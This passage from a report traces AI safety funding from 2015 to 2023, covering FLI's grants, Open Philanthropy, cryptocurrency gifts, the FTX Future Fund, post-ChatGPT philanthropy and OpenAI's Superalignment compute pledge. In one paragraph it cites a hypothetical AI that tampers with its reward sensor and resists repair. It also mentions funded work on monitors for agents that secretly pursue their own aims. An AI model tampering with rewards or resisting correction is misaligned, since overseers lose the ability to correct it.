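Open Philanthropy reviewed the results about a year and a half after the projects began. It judged that about eight of the 37 projects would not have been funded without its contribution. Six of those had gone fairly well, and two had made less progress than expected. Of all 37, it considered four particularly good for the growth of the field and another nine promising enough that it might have funded them directly. It thought that eight grants had gone to people in effective altruism who would probably have done similar work anyway. It had also grown more worried about researchers describing their existing work as safety research to win grants.

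The letter may also have drawn in public money, according to the review. An official at the National Science Foundation contacted Russell, partly because of the letter, and Russell argued for similar language in one of the foundation's calls for research. Open Philanthropy suspected, without specific evidence, that a programme on explainable AI at DARPA, the American military's research agency, was also connected with the round and its press coverage.

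### What became of the $10 million

FLI paid the first instalments in September 2015. It spent about $2.6 million on research grants that year, more than the $2 million that Musk's terms allowed, so Open Philanthropy or other donors must have supplied some of it. FLI paid longer grants as a series of one-year grants, which made it harder for the recipients to hire. The last of these ran until 31 August 2018 (Kumar, 2016, *Grants Timeline*).

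The first round committed $6 million of Musk's $10 million pledge. In a second competition in 2018, FLI awarded about $2 million to ten researchers for work on the safety of general-purpose AI. Musk shared the cost with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on such risks. The two rounds therefore used at most about $8 million of his pledge.

The tax filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* show that FLI's revenue was $2.1 million in 2015 and between $2.3 million and $3.3 million in each of the next three years. These figures are consistent with Musk paying his $10 million pledge in yearly portions, but they combine all donors, and the account at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation may have paid some grants without the money passing through FLI. The filings therefore cannot establish how much Musk ultimately paid.

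On 11 December 2015, Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory that aimed to develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, with $1 billion in commitments. The founders said they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this over the next few years. In March 2024, during a legal dispute with Musk, OpenAI stated that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors, a total of roughly $135 million, or about one-seventh of the amount announced.

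OpenAI also published emails from November 2015 in which Musk urged his partners to announce $1 billion, because the $100 million they had in mind would sound hopeless beside the budgets of Google and Facebook. He offered to cover whatever others did not provide. The $1 billion figure was therefore partly meant to attract attention. Concern about the dangers of AI was one of the founders' reasons for giving, but most of the money that arrived paid for building AI systems, so the pledge does not belong in a data series on safety funding.

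### Total spending from 2014 to 2016

A 2017 estimate published by AI Impacts puts spending on AI safety at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.3 million in 2015 and perhaps $6.6 million in 2016. By 2016, more than 50 organisations were doing some explicit work on the subject. Growth at MIRI and the first research by companies account for most of the increase in 2015. That year's total excludes the FLI grants, which the estimate counts only from 2016.

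The estimate assumes that 37% of the money was spent in 2016. On that assumption, the grants paid for about $2.5 million of work that year, equal to three-quarters of the $3.3 million increase. Their real contribution to growth was smaller, since some of the money, including part of Bostrom's award, probably replaced grants that were running out. Counting the grants when FLI paid them would move about $2.6 million into 2015 and raise that year's total to nearly $6 million, more than three times the 2014 total.

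## 2016 to November 2022: safety money before ChatGPT

Spending on AI safety work was perhaps $6.6 million in 2016. Over the next six years, Open Philanthropy alone gave several times that in an average year. Subtracting its 2023 grants from McAleese's all-time figure for Open Philanthropy leaves at most $290 million for 2022 and earlier, or an average of about $41 million a year from 2016 to 2022.

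The yearly totals varied around that average depending on when a few very large grants were made. Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was about $257,000, but its mean was $1.67 million. The totals therefore don't reliably show how donors reacted to the news.

Public attention to AI was comparatively low for most of the period, and Shen's newspaper count rises most steeply after it ended. But one famous burst of coverage came near the start.

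### AlphaGo as a test

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. The match made news around the world. If publicity about AI brings in safety money, a new donor or a larger budget should have appeared in the following months.

Open Philanthropy's interest in AI predates the AlphaGo match. It raised AI's priority twice in 2015, the second time six months before the match. On 6 May 2016, less than two months after the match, its head announced that risks from advanced AI would be a major priority for the year (Karnofsky 2016, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). That September, *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* named Open Philanthropy as the latest funder to make the subject a chief concern. AlphaGo may have made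 the staff more confident in a decision they had already taken.

In a second statement from May 2016, which Coefficient Giving still publishes, Karnofsky wrote that far too little work was being done on the problem "despite recent media attention". He knew of no other private funder on Open Philanthropy's scale. Musk, who had paid for most of the 2015 grants, was putting his time and much of his money into OpenAI.

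Contributions to FLI rose by more than half in 2016 but fell most of the way back in 2017, according to the tax filings that ProPublica collects. Smaller donors who had watched the match might have given some of the increase, though part of the money was probably Musk's. Even if these donors gave the whole increase, they did not keep giving at that level.

In 2017, MIRI received $1.01 million in ether, the cryptocurrency of the Ethereum network, from an anonymous investor, and major support in its fundraiser from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum (MIRI, *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin*, 2021). Ether's price rose many times over that year, which explains the timing of the gifts better than the 2016 AlphaGo match does.

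So there is no sign that AlphaGo brought in a new safety donor or budget. The test is limited, because most of the coverage was about a game and gave readers little reason to think of danger. AlphaGo was also evidence of technical progress, so it could have changed what existing donors expected from AI even without the press coverage.

### Open Philanthropy's case for AI

Open Philanthropy judged causes by how important they were, how much other funders neglected them, and whether more money could achieve anything. Karnofsky's argument on importance began with what he called transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10% or more. He considered that figure moderately robust and was much more confident that the chance was at least 1%.

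He then compared AI with other causes Open Philanthropy might fund, such as American policy reform. If transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving, preparing for it has a tenth of the expected value it would have if arrival were certain. Karnofsky thought the stakes were so much larger than in the other causes that AI still came out ahead. He worried about misuse by authoritarians or terrorists, and about accidents in which a capable system pursues a badly specified goal. For example, a system that learns by maximising a reward signal might tamper with the sensor that measures the reward, and resist anyone who tried to repair it. He did not think a global catastrophe of this kind was likely overall, and said the people he had consulted gave widely varying estimates of the risk.

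For a long time his main doubt had been whether money could help. He thought transformative AI might be more than a century away, and that researchers might eventually build it with methods that made current safety work irrelevant. He changed his mind partly because he now took seriously the possibility that it would arrive within 20 years, and partly because he had learned from researchers about technical problems that seemed worth studying whenever it arrived.

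Karnofsky's reasoning gave Open Philanthropy little cause to increase its giving when AI was in the news. He thought philanthropy was best at steadily supporting organisations and fields that might take many years to prove useful. He also saw publicity as a risk, since attempts to publicise the dangers of AI had already contributed to inaccurate reporting and might lead to bad regulation. For 2016, Open Philanthropy mainly committed senior staff time, because he wasn't sure it would find any very large grants to make that year. Dewey (2017), the officer in charge of the programme, said in the talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* that senior staff were still spending much of their time on AI.

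### The large grants

The first very large grant came in 2017, when Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit, according to Forbes India. If the foundation paid it in full, this was more than a fifth of the roughly $135 million that OpenAI says its nonprofit raised from donors. The couple received no stake in OpenAI. As with other donations to OpenAI, it is unclear whether the grant counts as safety money. Including it affects the totals, since $30 million is about a tenth of the most Open Philanthropy could have given to AI safety by the end of 2022.

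Open Philanthropy also funded the older safety organisations on a new scale. In 2020 it gave MIRI about $7.7 million, eight times what MIRI had spent in all of 2014. One of its main university grantees was the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell. In 2021 it awarded the centre $11 million, more than 30 times Russell's grant in the 2015 competition, which let the centre plan its budget until about 2026 regardless of public interest in AI. McAleese believes that Open Philanthropy and similar funds paid for most of the academic groups working on AI safety, so the growth in university research during these years largely reflected their grants.

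### The cryptocurrency gifts of 2021

In spring 2021, with cryptocurrency prices near record highs, two people who had supported MIRI in 2017 gave again. The anonymous investor donated 3,001 MKR, a token that gives its owner a vote in running a lending system on Ethereum. MIRI sold the tokens for $15,592,829. The donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million a year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million from 2025. On 12 May, Buterin gave 1,050 ether, worth $4,378,159. The two gifts totaled almost $20 million, and MIRI called them unprecedented for individuals.

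Buterin's gift to FLI was far larger and much harder to value. It consisted mostly of Shiba Inu, a joke currency created in August 2020 by an anonymous developer called Ryoshi. Fortune (2021) reports Ryoshi's claim that he gave Buterin half of all the coins. Buterin gave some of these coins to Covid relief in India, and Fortune questioned how much of that donation anyone could turn into cash. FLI faced the same problem, because a price quoted for small trades may collapse when one owner tries to sell a large share of the supply.

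FLI's tax filings give the following figures:

| Year | Contributions | Spending, including grants | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $3.3 million | $2.7 million | $1.2 million |
| 2017 | $2.3 million | $2.0 million | $1.5 million |
| 2018 | $2.7 million | $3.0 million | $1.2 million |
| 2019 | $2.4 million | $1.3 million | $2.3 million |
| 2020 | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $2.4 million |
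| 2021 | $670.5 million | $16.1 million | $537.1 million |
| 2022 | $0.02 million | $379.0 million | $11.6 million |

Almost all of the $670.5 million in 2021 was the cryptocurrency gift, which FLI valued at about $665 million on receipt. FLI lost $123.6 million on asset sales that year. The tokens brought in about $540 million if FLI had sold them all by December. Otherwise, the final amount depended on their price in 2022.

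The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lost another $150.8 million on its investments in 2022, according to accounts it filed with the German parliament's lobbying register. Some of this loss may have been on ordinary shares and bonds, because FLI also earned $4.4 million in dividends and interest that year. Its losses over the two years totaled about $274 million, or 41% of the contributions it recorded in 2021.

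The accounts also list $372.7 million in grants to other charities in 2022, but much of this money seems to have gone into reserve. Counting it all as safety grants would therefore overstate funding in the year of ChatGPT's release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, part of Buterin's 2021 gift serves as an endowment, and such funds covered most of the $46.2 million that FLI spent in 2025, some of it on publicity. FLI itself had net assets of only $5.1 million at the end of 2024, so other organisations must have been holding the endowment.

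### Anthropic's first investors

Safety donors also invested in Anthropic, a company that former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021. On 28 May 2021 it announced a first investment round of $124 million. Jaan Tallinn led the round, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also took part. Anthropic (2021) said it would use the money for research on large AI systems that people could steer, interpret and rely on.

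Anthropic's $124 million round differed from a safety grant because the investors received shares and the research required Anthropic to build powerful models of its own. Moskovitz's stake was worth an estimated $500 million by November 2025, several times the value of the entire round. Counting the $124 million as safety funding would treat the cost of building those models as safety spending.

The round does help with the question of timing, because two of the largest safety donors made a costly commitment eighteen months before ChatGPT, when few people outside the field had heard of large language models. Tuna told Forbes that they had invested "before it was obvious that these [AI] labs would make money".

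Anthropic raised $580 million in a second round in 2022. It says Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round. Tallinn and two of Bankman-Fried's senior colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also invested. Bankman-Fried's companies reportedly supplied $500 million of the total, far more than his foundation ever gave to AI safety.

### The FTX Future Fund

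Bankman-Fried had become rich from cryptocurrency, and Forbes put his fortune at $24 billion in mid-2022. In late February 2022 his foundation opened the Future Fund, which aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Its staff planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and said they could give up to $1 billion.

By the end of June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Of these, 76 were for AI, at a total cost of about $20 million. The rest went to causes such as preparing for pandemics and expanding the effective altruism movement. The staff distributed the money in three ways:

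| Method | Who chose the projects | All grants | Grants for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | More than 100 outsiders with budgets of their own, and others who could recommend grants | 168, for $31 million | 60, for $11 million |
| Open call | Staff, from public applications | 69, for $27 million | 15, for $5 million |
| Staff-led | Staff, without a call | 25, for $73 million | 1, for $5 million |

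Most of the AI grants came through regranting, in which the outsiders each received between $100,000 and a few million dollars to give away. The staff checked these grants mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually approved them within 72 hours. This let people in the field fund small projects that a central office would have missed or taken months to assess.

Researchers sought funding even without a peak of public attention to AI. The open call drew over 1,700 applications across all causes in three weeks, almost six times as many as FLI had received in 2015. The fund accepted about 4% of them.

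By August the fund had granted $32 million for AI safety, by McAleese's count. The largest grants included $5 million to Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, and $1.5 million to Lionel Levine at Cornell University for theoretical work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. By November the fund had given over $190 million across all causes, according to Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022). It had been expected to provide up to 40% of effective altruists' grants for the long-term future that year.

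### The collapse of FTX

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Its customers had rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not repay them because it had passed much of their money to Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. A court later sent him to prison for fraud.

The Future Fund closed at once, and some of its grantees lost money they had already received. In an American bankruptcy, the people managing the bankrupt company can demand the return of certain payments made shortly before the filing, to share the money among its creditors. Many grants made after 11 August had to be returned, which is why McAleese leaves out everything after the start of that month. Other grantees had been promised money but not paid. The investment in Anthropic differed because FTX had received shares that the bankruptcy managers could sell.

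Open Philanthropy held no money in FTX, but many organisations that had relied on the Future Fund now asked it for funding. It paused most new commitments for AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism while it decided how much more selective to be. Staff expected the pause to last about a month. Open Philanthropy still made some urgent grants, honoured existing commitments and planned to spend billions of dollars on these causes over the coming decades.

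OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, nineteen days after the bankruptcy. By then, one of the largest sources of safety grants had disappeared, and the largest, Open Philanthropy, had paused most new commitments. Some increase in grants was therefore likely in early 2023 even without ChatGPT, as Open Philanthropy returned to the applications it had put aside. A comparison that starts in December 2022 would overstate ChatGPT's effect by including this recovery.

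### Cryptocurrency, share prices and attention

McAleese's figures and MIRI's records allow a rough total for 2016 to 2022. The amounts for Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) are upper limits, found by subtracting 2023 from their totals to date:

| Source | AI safety money, 2016 to 2022 |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | up to $290 million |
| FTX Future Fund | $32 million |
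| SFF | up to $23 million |
| The two gifts to MIRI in 2021 | $20 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $6 million |
| Total without Buterin's gift to FLI | about $370 million |

This comes to about $53 million a year, roughly 30 times what the field spent in 2014. Most of it came from one foundation that had chosen the cause before AlphaGo. The field therefore grew a great deal while public attention was low, without another peak to sustain it.

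Excluding Buterin's gift to FLI, cryptocurrency supplied about 14% of the total, through the Future Fund and the two gifts to MIRI. Including his gift raises the share to almost 70% at the value FLI first recorded, or nearer 60% after FLI's losses. On any of these counts, the cryptocurrency money was concentrated in 2021 and 2022, when a few people had suddenly become very rich. Buterin and the anonymous donor had both supported MIRI in 2017, so the boom probably explains the size of their later gifts better than it explains their interest in AI.

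Share prices affected Open Philanthropy more slowly. It had planned to double its grants across all causes in 2022, from roughly $400 million the year before, and to triple them by 2025. After a fall in the stock market reduced its assets, it changed its plans midway through the year. It reported recommending over $650 million in 2022, still an increase of more than 60%. Over a longer period, its yearly giving shows little correlation with Bloomberg's estimates of Moskovitz's wealth. A large foundation can keep increasing its grants through a bad year because it spends only a small part of its assets at a time, whereas the Future Fund depended on a single company and closed when that company collapsed.

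Earlier publicity may still have helped recruit some of the donors. The two cryptocurrency investors were giving to MIRI within three years of *Superintelligence* and the warnings from Hawking and Musk. If those warnings first drew them to the subject, part of the 2021 money was a very late result of the 2014 publicity. Dates alone can't rule that out, and the donors' public gifts don't show when they became interested.

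## 2023: philanthropic and company money after ChatGPT

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the FTX Future Fund had just closed and Open Philanthropy had paused most new commitments on AI risk. Over the next year, news outlets began to cover the dangers of AI routinely, and AI companies began to promise money and computing power for safety work. Philanthropic giving to AI safety probably did not rise in 2023, because Jaan Tallinn's increased giving replaced only part of the money lost when FTX collapsed.

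### The attention peak

ChatGPT drew the first wave of interest. UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March. Warnings of catastrophe reached a mass audience over the next few months. On 22 March FLI published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The New York Times reported on 1 May that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create deep learning, had left Google to speak freely about the risks. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

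In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. It had been 37% in November 2021. Over the same eight months in 2022–23, the share who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% to 33%.

Pew ran its December survey about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, so the release had barely changed the level of concern by then. Almost all of the increase came in the months that included the letter, Hinton's departure and the extinction statement. The surveys are too far apart to show which of these mattered most, and worried respondents may have been thinking about jobs or privacy. Still, they suggest measuring any lag in funding from two dates, December 2022 for interest in AI generally and late March 2023 for alarm about its dangers. A donor who decided in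 February 2023 could have been reacting to ChatGPT but not to the letter.

### Did philanthropic giving rise?

McAleese estimates that in 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $46 million, SFF $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund $4.3 million. For 2022, the only yearly figure on the same definition is the Future Fund's $32 million, and the other three funders' totals must be inferred from less direct evidence.

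SFF gave at most $23 million to AI safety from 2019 to 2022, or about $6 million a year. The Long-Term Future Fund paid out $12.16 million across all its causes between January 2022 and April 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). If it spent that money evenly over the period, it paid out about $9 million in 2022. If two-thirds of that went to AI, the share McAleese assumes for 2023, the AI total for 2022 was about $6 million. This estimate is probably too high, because it would leave only about $6 million of McAleese's all-time total for all the fund's earlier years combined.

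Open Philanthropy's AI grants are the largest unknown. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (March 2024), its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that its grants on catastrophic risks, which include AI and pandemics, had not "increased much yet" in 2023. The table assumes that its AI grants were the same in both years.

| Funder | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $46 million (assumed unchanged) | $46 million |
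| SFF | $6 million (average for 2019 to 2022) | $30 million |
| FTX Future Fund | $32 million | none |
| Long-Term Future Fund | up to $6 million | $4 million |
| Total | about $90 million | about $80 million |

On these figures, philanthropic giving fell by about a tenth. The total could have risen only if Open Philanthropy gave less than about $36 million to AI safety in 2022 and then increased its grants by more than a quarter, which doesn't fit Berger's description. A shift from pandemics to AI within the same budget could have produced such an increase, so a small rise remains possible. The Future Fund's $32 million may also overstate what grantees were able to keep, but neither possibility would mean that funding surged in 2023.

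Giving by the surviving funders rose by roughly $20 million. SFF accounted for nearly all of the increase, giving $7 million more to AI safety in 2023 than in the previous four years combined.

### Tallinn's larger year

SFF held two grant rounds in 2023, both mainly with Tallinn's money. In its procedure, called the S-Process, several advisers each estimate how valuable the first dollars given to an applicant would be, and how quickly that value falls as the applicant receives more. A computer program then allocates money for each adviser in turn, giving it to the applicants that adviser values most at that point. The funders decide how much weight to give each adviser. An applicant can therefore win a grant because one adviser is enthusiastic, even if the others are not.

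The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) names three of the six advisers for the first round, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI. The results were public by 30 April, when Austin (2023) noted them in *Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 H1 recs*. They included $3,247,000 for a team at the Alignment Research Center that tested AI models for dangerous abilities and later became the independent organisation METR. The announcement came a month after the pause letter, but the advisers had needed time beforehand to read and discuss the applications. The letter is therefore unlikely to explain much of the first round, though ChatGPT might explain more.

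The second round was larger. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) expected to distribute $21.29 million, slightly more than the top of its advance estimate of $9 million to $21 million. The S-Process recommended only $9.16 million of this. Another $9.62 million came through Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that began in 2022 and had aimed to give away $5 million in its first round. Tallinn asked for its grants to appear in the same announcement. The remaining $2.51 million was mainly advances that SFF had already paid and $1 million that Tallinn gave directly to Max Tegmark's research group at MIT.

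Some of the $21.29 million falls outside AI safety, including more than $1.4 million that went to three organisations working on pandemics and biological security. Adding the two funds' grants together would double-count the roughly $760,000 that the Long-Term Future Fund was to receive. FLI was the only other funder in the round, with about $1.5 million in the published list.

A few of the second-round grants look like responses to the spring's publicity. Lightspeed awarded $20,000 to PauseAI, a protest group that formed in 2023, and about $119,000 to two people working for a moratorium on advanced AI. These grants made up less than 1% of the round. The larger sums mostly went to research groups and training programmes. The lists don't show why Tallinn gave so much more in total. He had been giving to the field for more than a decade, and the closure of the Future Fund had left many of its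 projects looking for money.

### Open Philanthropy's budget

Open Philanthropy ended its pause on 30 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. Karnofsky (2023) announced this in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* and repeated the reasons he had given in November 2022 for becoming more selective: more projects were competing for its money, shares in Meta had fallen, and the field had grown. Some of Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants only replaced money that the Future Fund had promised but could no longer pay.

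Much of Moskovitz's fortune was still in Meta, the company that owns Facebook, so Meta's share price affected Open Philanthropy's available assets. According to Berger, these fell by about half during 2022 and had regained half of the loss by March 2024, which put them at about three-quarters of their level at the end of 2021. Open Philanthropy's giving to all causes still rose from over $650 million in 2022 to over $750 million in 2023, but most of the increase seems to have gone to causes other than catastrophic risks. Its two largest grants ever, worth $129 million together, paid for malaria prevention and vitamin A supplements in 2023.

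A shortage of staff also held back the AI grants. Open Philanthropy's catastrophic-risk grants had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of staff making them had only doubled, so each person was responsible for at least three times as much money as before. Berger considered the slow hiring a mistake, because Open Philanthropy couldn't take up all the opportunities that appeared as AI risk became a public issue. In 2023 it put more effort into recruiting grantmakers than into increasing grants, and it expected to hire 10 to 15 people from one large recruitment round.

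Open Philanthropy was also reconsidering how to divide its money. Until then, about 70% had gone to global health and wellbeing and 30% to catastrophic risks and related work. In *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, Berger dates the decision to review this split to autumn 2022 and links it to the fall in assets. The publicity after ChatGPT therefore did not prompt the review, although it could have influenced the result.

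The review ended with a plan to roughly double spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, if Open Philanthropy could find good enough projects. One reason was the collapse of the Future Fund, which Open Philanthropy had expected to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars. The collapse cut the field's expected future funding by more than half. Open Philanthropy generally assumes that the value of another dollar is inversely proportional to the money already available, so if a field's expected funding falls from $2 billion to $1 billion, each additional dollar is assumed to do twice as much good.

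Publicity had a mixed effect on the case for giving. By 2024 mainstream news outlets regularly discussed catastrophic risk from AI, so the subject no longer lacked attention. But sixteen months after ChatGPT's release, Berger still saw little money for the problem from other philanthropists. He also thought new legislation, international meetings and government safety institutes had made grants more likely to achieve something. Rapid technical progress had persuaded him that AI would have larger effects than he had expected, although some of his colleagues had already assumed such progress.

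Public attention thus had some influence on Open Philanthropy's plans, but much less on the grants it made in 2023. It opened two calls for proposals in response to the year's new AI models. One was for tests of AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and the other was for research on the effects of language models. Both were still accepting applications in March 2024, so many of the resulting grants would count towards 2024 or later. Open Philanthropy had also recommended $15.7 million for safety research on deep learning systems after an earlier call, and Berger lists such projects among the achievements of 2022. Any of that money spent in 2023 therefore came from grants that the new attention to AI had not prompted.

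### The foundations' $200 million

The largest philanthropic pledge of 2023 came from ten foundations outside the usual group of safety donors, including the Ford, MacArthur and Packard foundations, the Omidyar Network and the Open Society Foundations. On 1 November, US Vice President Kamala Harris announced in London that they had committed more than $200 million to AI work in the public interest, about two and a half times what the main safety funders gave that year.

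Very little of the $200 million pledge can be counted as AI safety funding. The foundations aimed to protect democracy and rights, develop AI for the public good, help workers adapt to it, make AI companies more accountable, and support international rules. Some work on accountability and international rules might also reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but the announcement didn't break the money down by subject or year. Berger's remark about the lack of other philanthropic money came almost five months later, which also suggests that the safety share was small. The pledge is good evidence that large foundations had become interested in AI, but adding the full amount to a series on safety grants would be misleading.

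The date is also weak evidence of when the foundations made their decisions. Harris spoke on the first day of an international summit on AI safety in Britain, and the summit gave any organisation with an AI commitment a reason to announce it that week.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

On 5 July 2023, five weeks after the extinction statement, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a new team led by its cofounder Ilya Sutskever and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means the specialised chips, or time on them, that researchers need to train and test AI models. It's a major expense at a company like OpenAI, so the pledge could have been a very large contribution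 to safety research, but OpenAI didn't give its value in dollars.

The promise covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the company did not have to increase that amount as it acquired more chips. If it had secured 100 chips by then and 1,000 three years later, the promised 20 chips would be 2% of the new total.

The phrase "over the next four years" was also unclear. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source who said OpenAI never told the team whether it would receive 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the last year. The first reading would give the team four times as much computing power as the second.

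The team's allocation fell far short on any of these readings. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI allocated the team's chips through the ordinary budget, which was reviewed each quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for more between reviews. Five of the sources thought the problem worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever joined the board's failed attempt to dismiss chief executive Sam Altman and then stopped coming to work. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start.

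Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not answer his questions. But when Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which supports at least part of their account. OpenAI could argue that work elsewhere in the company should count, because its original announcement offered the computing power for superintelligence alignment and expected many teams to contribute, but it has not published figures that would test this argument. The four years also run until July 2027, but providing nearly all the computing power at the end would not help the team, which no longer exists.

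OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team of about 25 people after Sutskever and Leike resigned, and reassigned the remaining members. By August several more safety researchers had left the company, including another cofounder, John Schulman, according to Fortune (2024). The team had published some research, notably experiments in December 2023 on whether a weaker AI model could supervise a stronger one. A lack of chips kept the team from trying more ambitious ideas, one of Kahn's sources said.

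The timing is consistent with publicity leading to the promise, but ChatGPT's success could have caused both. That success made OpenAI famous and helped it attract far more investment, including a reported $10 billion from Microsoft in 2023. It also gave the company more computing power to promise and more reason to worry about the systems it might build next.

### The companies' cash grants

Companies also promised money to outside researchers. On 25 October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced a $10 million AI Safety Fund. On 14 December OpenAI announced another $10 million in Superalignment Fast Grants. Together, the two programmes came to a quarter of what the main philanthropic funders gave to AI safety that year.

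Philanthropic donors supplied part of the $20 million. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* describes the programme as a partnership with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, whose philanthropy reportedly paid at least half. If so, OpenAI paid at most $5 million. Schmidt's philanthropy also contributed to the AI Safety Fund, as did Tallinn, the Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The companies would therefore have paid less than $15 million of the two funds' combined total. Packard also took part in the $200 million pledge, so adding the announcements together could count some of its money twice.

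OpenAI offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to university laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for research and computing. Applicants didn't need experience in alignment, because OpenAI wanted to bring new people into the field. It promised decisions within four weeks of the deadline.

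At least some of this money reached researchers. In November 2024, Oxford's Department of Engineering Science announced that it had won a grant and reported an acceptance rate below 2% (*Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research*, 2024). In 2015, about one in eight applicants to FLI's competition had succeeded. The two programmes had different rules, and an easy application attracts weak proposals, but the low rate suggests that interest in safety research had grown faster than this source of funding. The department announced the award six months after OpenAI dissolved the team that the programme was named after.

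The AI Safety Fund distributed its money slowly. The Frontier Model Forum announced a second group of 11 grantees more than a year and a half after the fund began. The Forum chose them from over 100 proposals and gave them over $5 million, more than half of the fund's total. The nonprofit Apollo Research received a grant to build monitors for AI agents that secretly pursue their own aims, and the University of Toronto received one to study how groups of AI agents might punish bad behaviour. Other projects tested whether AI could help people carry out biological or cyber attacks. The Meridian Institute, which managed the fund at first, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over the remaining money. A data series based on announcements would count the whole $10 million in 2023, even though most grantees received nothing until much later.

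### What the companies' own teams cost

Companies probably spent more on their own safety researchers than on outside grants, but they did not publish the amounts. McAleese's estimate for four companies' teams uses this formula:

yearly cost = number of researchers × median salary × 2

He based the factor of two on the tax returns of two nonprofits. MIRI spent 1.6 times as much in total as it spent on wages, and Redwood Research, a safety laboratory in Berkeley, spent 3.3 times as much. The spending beyond wages covers taxes, benefits, offices and computing.

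| Company | Safety researchers | Median salary | Cost per researcher | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 5 to 20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1.6 million to $15 million |
| OpenAI | 5 to 20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $2.9 million to $20 million |
| Anthropic | 10 to 40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $6.2 million to $32 million |
| Conjecture | 5 to 15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $1.2 million to $5.5 million |

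The midpoints of the team-size ranges give $5 million for Google DeepMind, $7.5 million for OpenAI, $15 million for Anthropic and $3 million for Conjecture, a small London company that began in 2022. The total is $30.5 million. McAleese's own calculation, which allowed the inputs to vary, gave $32 million, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He apparently rounded down Anthropic's cost per researcher, since twice its median salary would be $720,000. Using that figure would add $3 million to the $30.5 million total.

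The factor of two makes a larger difference. Replacing it with MIRI's ratio would reduce the $32 million to about $26 million, while Redwood's would increase it to about $53 million. Redwood may be the better comparison because, like the companies, it runs experiments on AI models.

The estimate for OpenAI also looks low. The Superalignment team had about 25 people in May 2024, above the top of McAleese's range, and OpenAI had other staff working on the safety of its current products. At $600,000 each, 25 people would cost $15 million a year, twice the middle estimate. That figure excludes the computing power that OpenAI promised in July 2023.

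McAleese's figure covers a single year, so it can't show whether companies increased their safety spending after ChatGPT. No comparable total for company safety teams was public by October 2026. The amounts companies publish are mostly contributions to outside research, such as OpenAI's £5.6 million towards a £27 million alignment fund listed by the UK AI Security Institute.

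## 2023 to 2026: governments set up and pay for safety institutes

Soon after a peak of attention, Britain became the first country to promise a large sum for an official body on advanced AI. On 24 April 2023 its government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Within seven months the taskforce had become a permanent institute for testing such systems, and several other countries set up their own institutes over the next year. British ministers and officials explained to Parliament why they had acted, which makes this case easier to examine than most private gifts.

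### The £100 million taskforce

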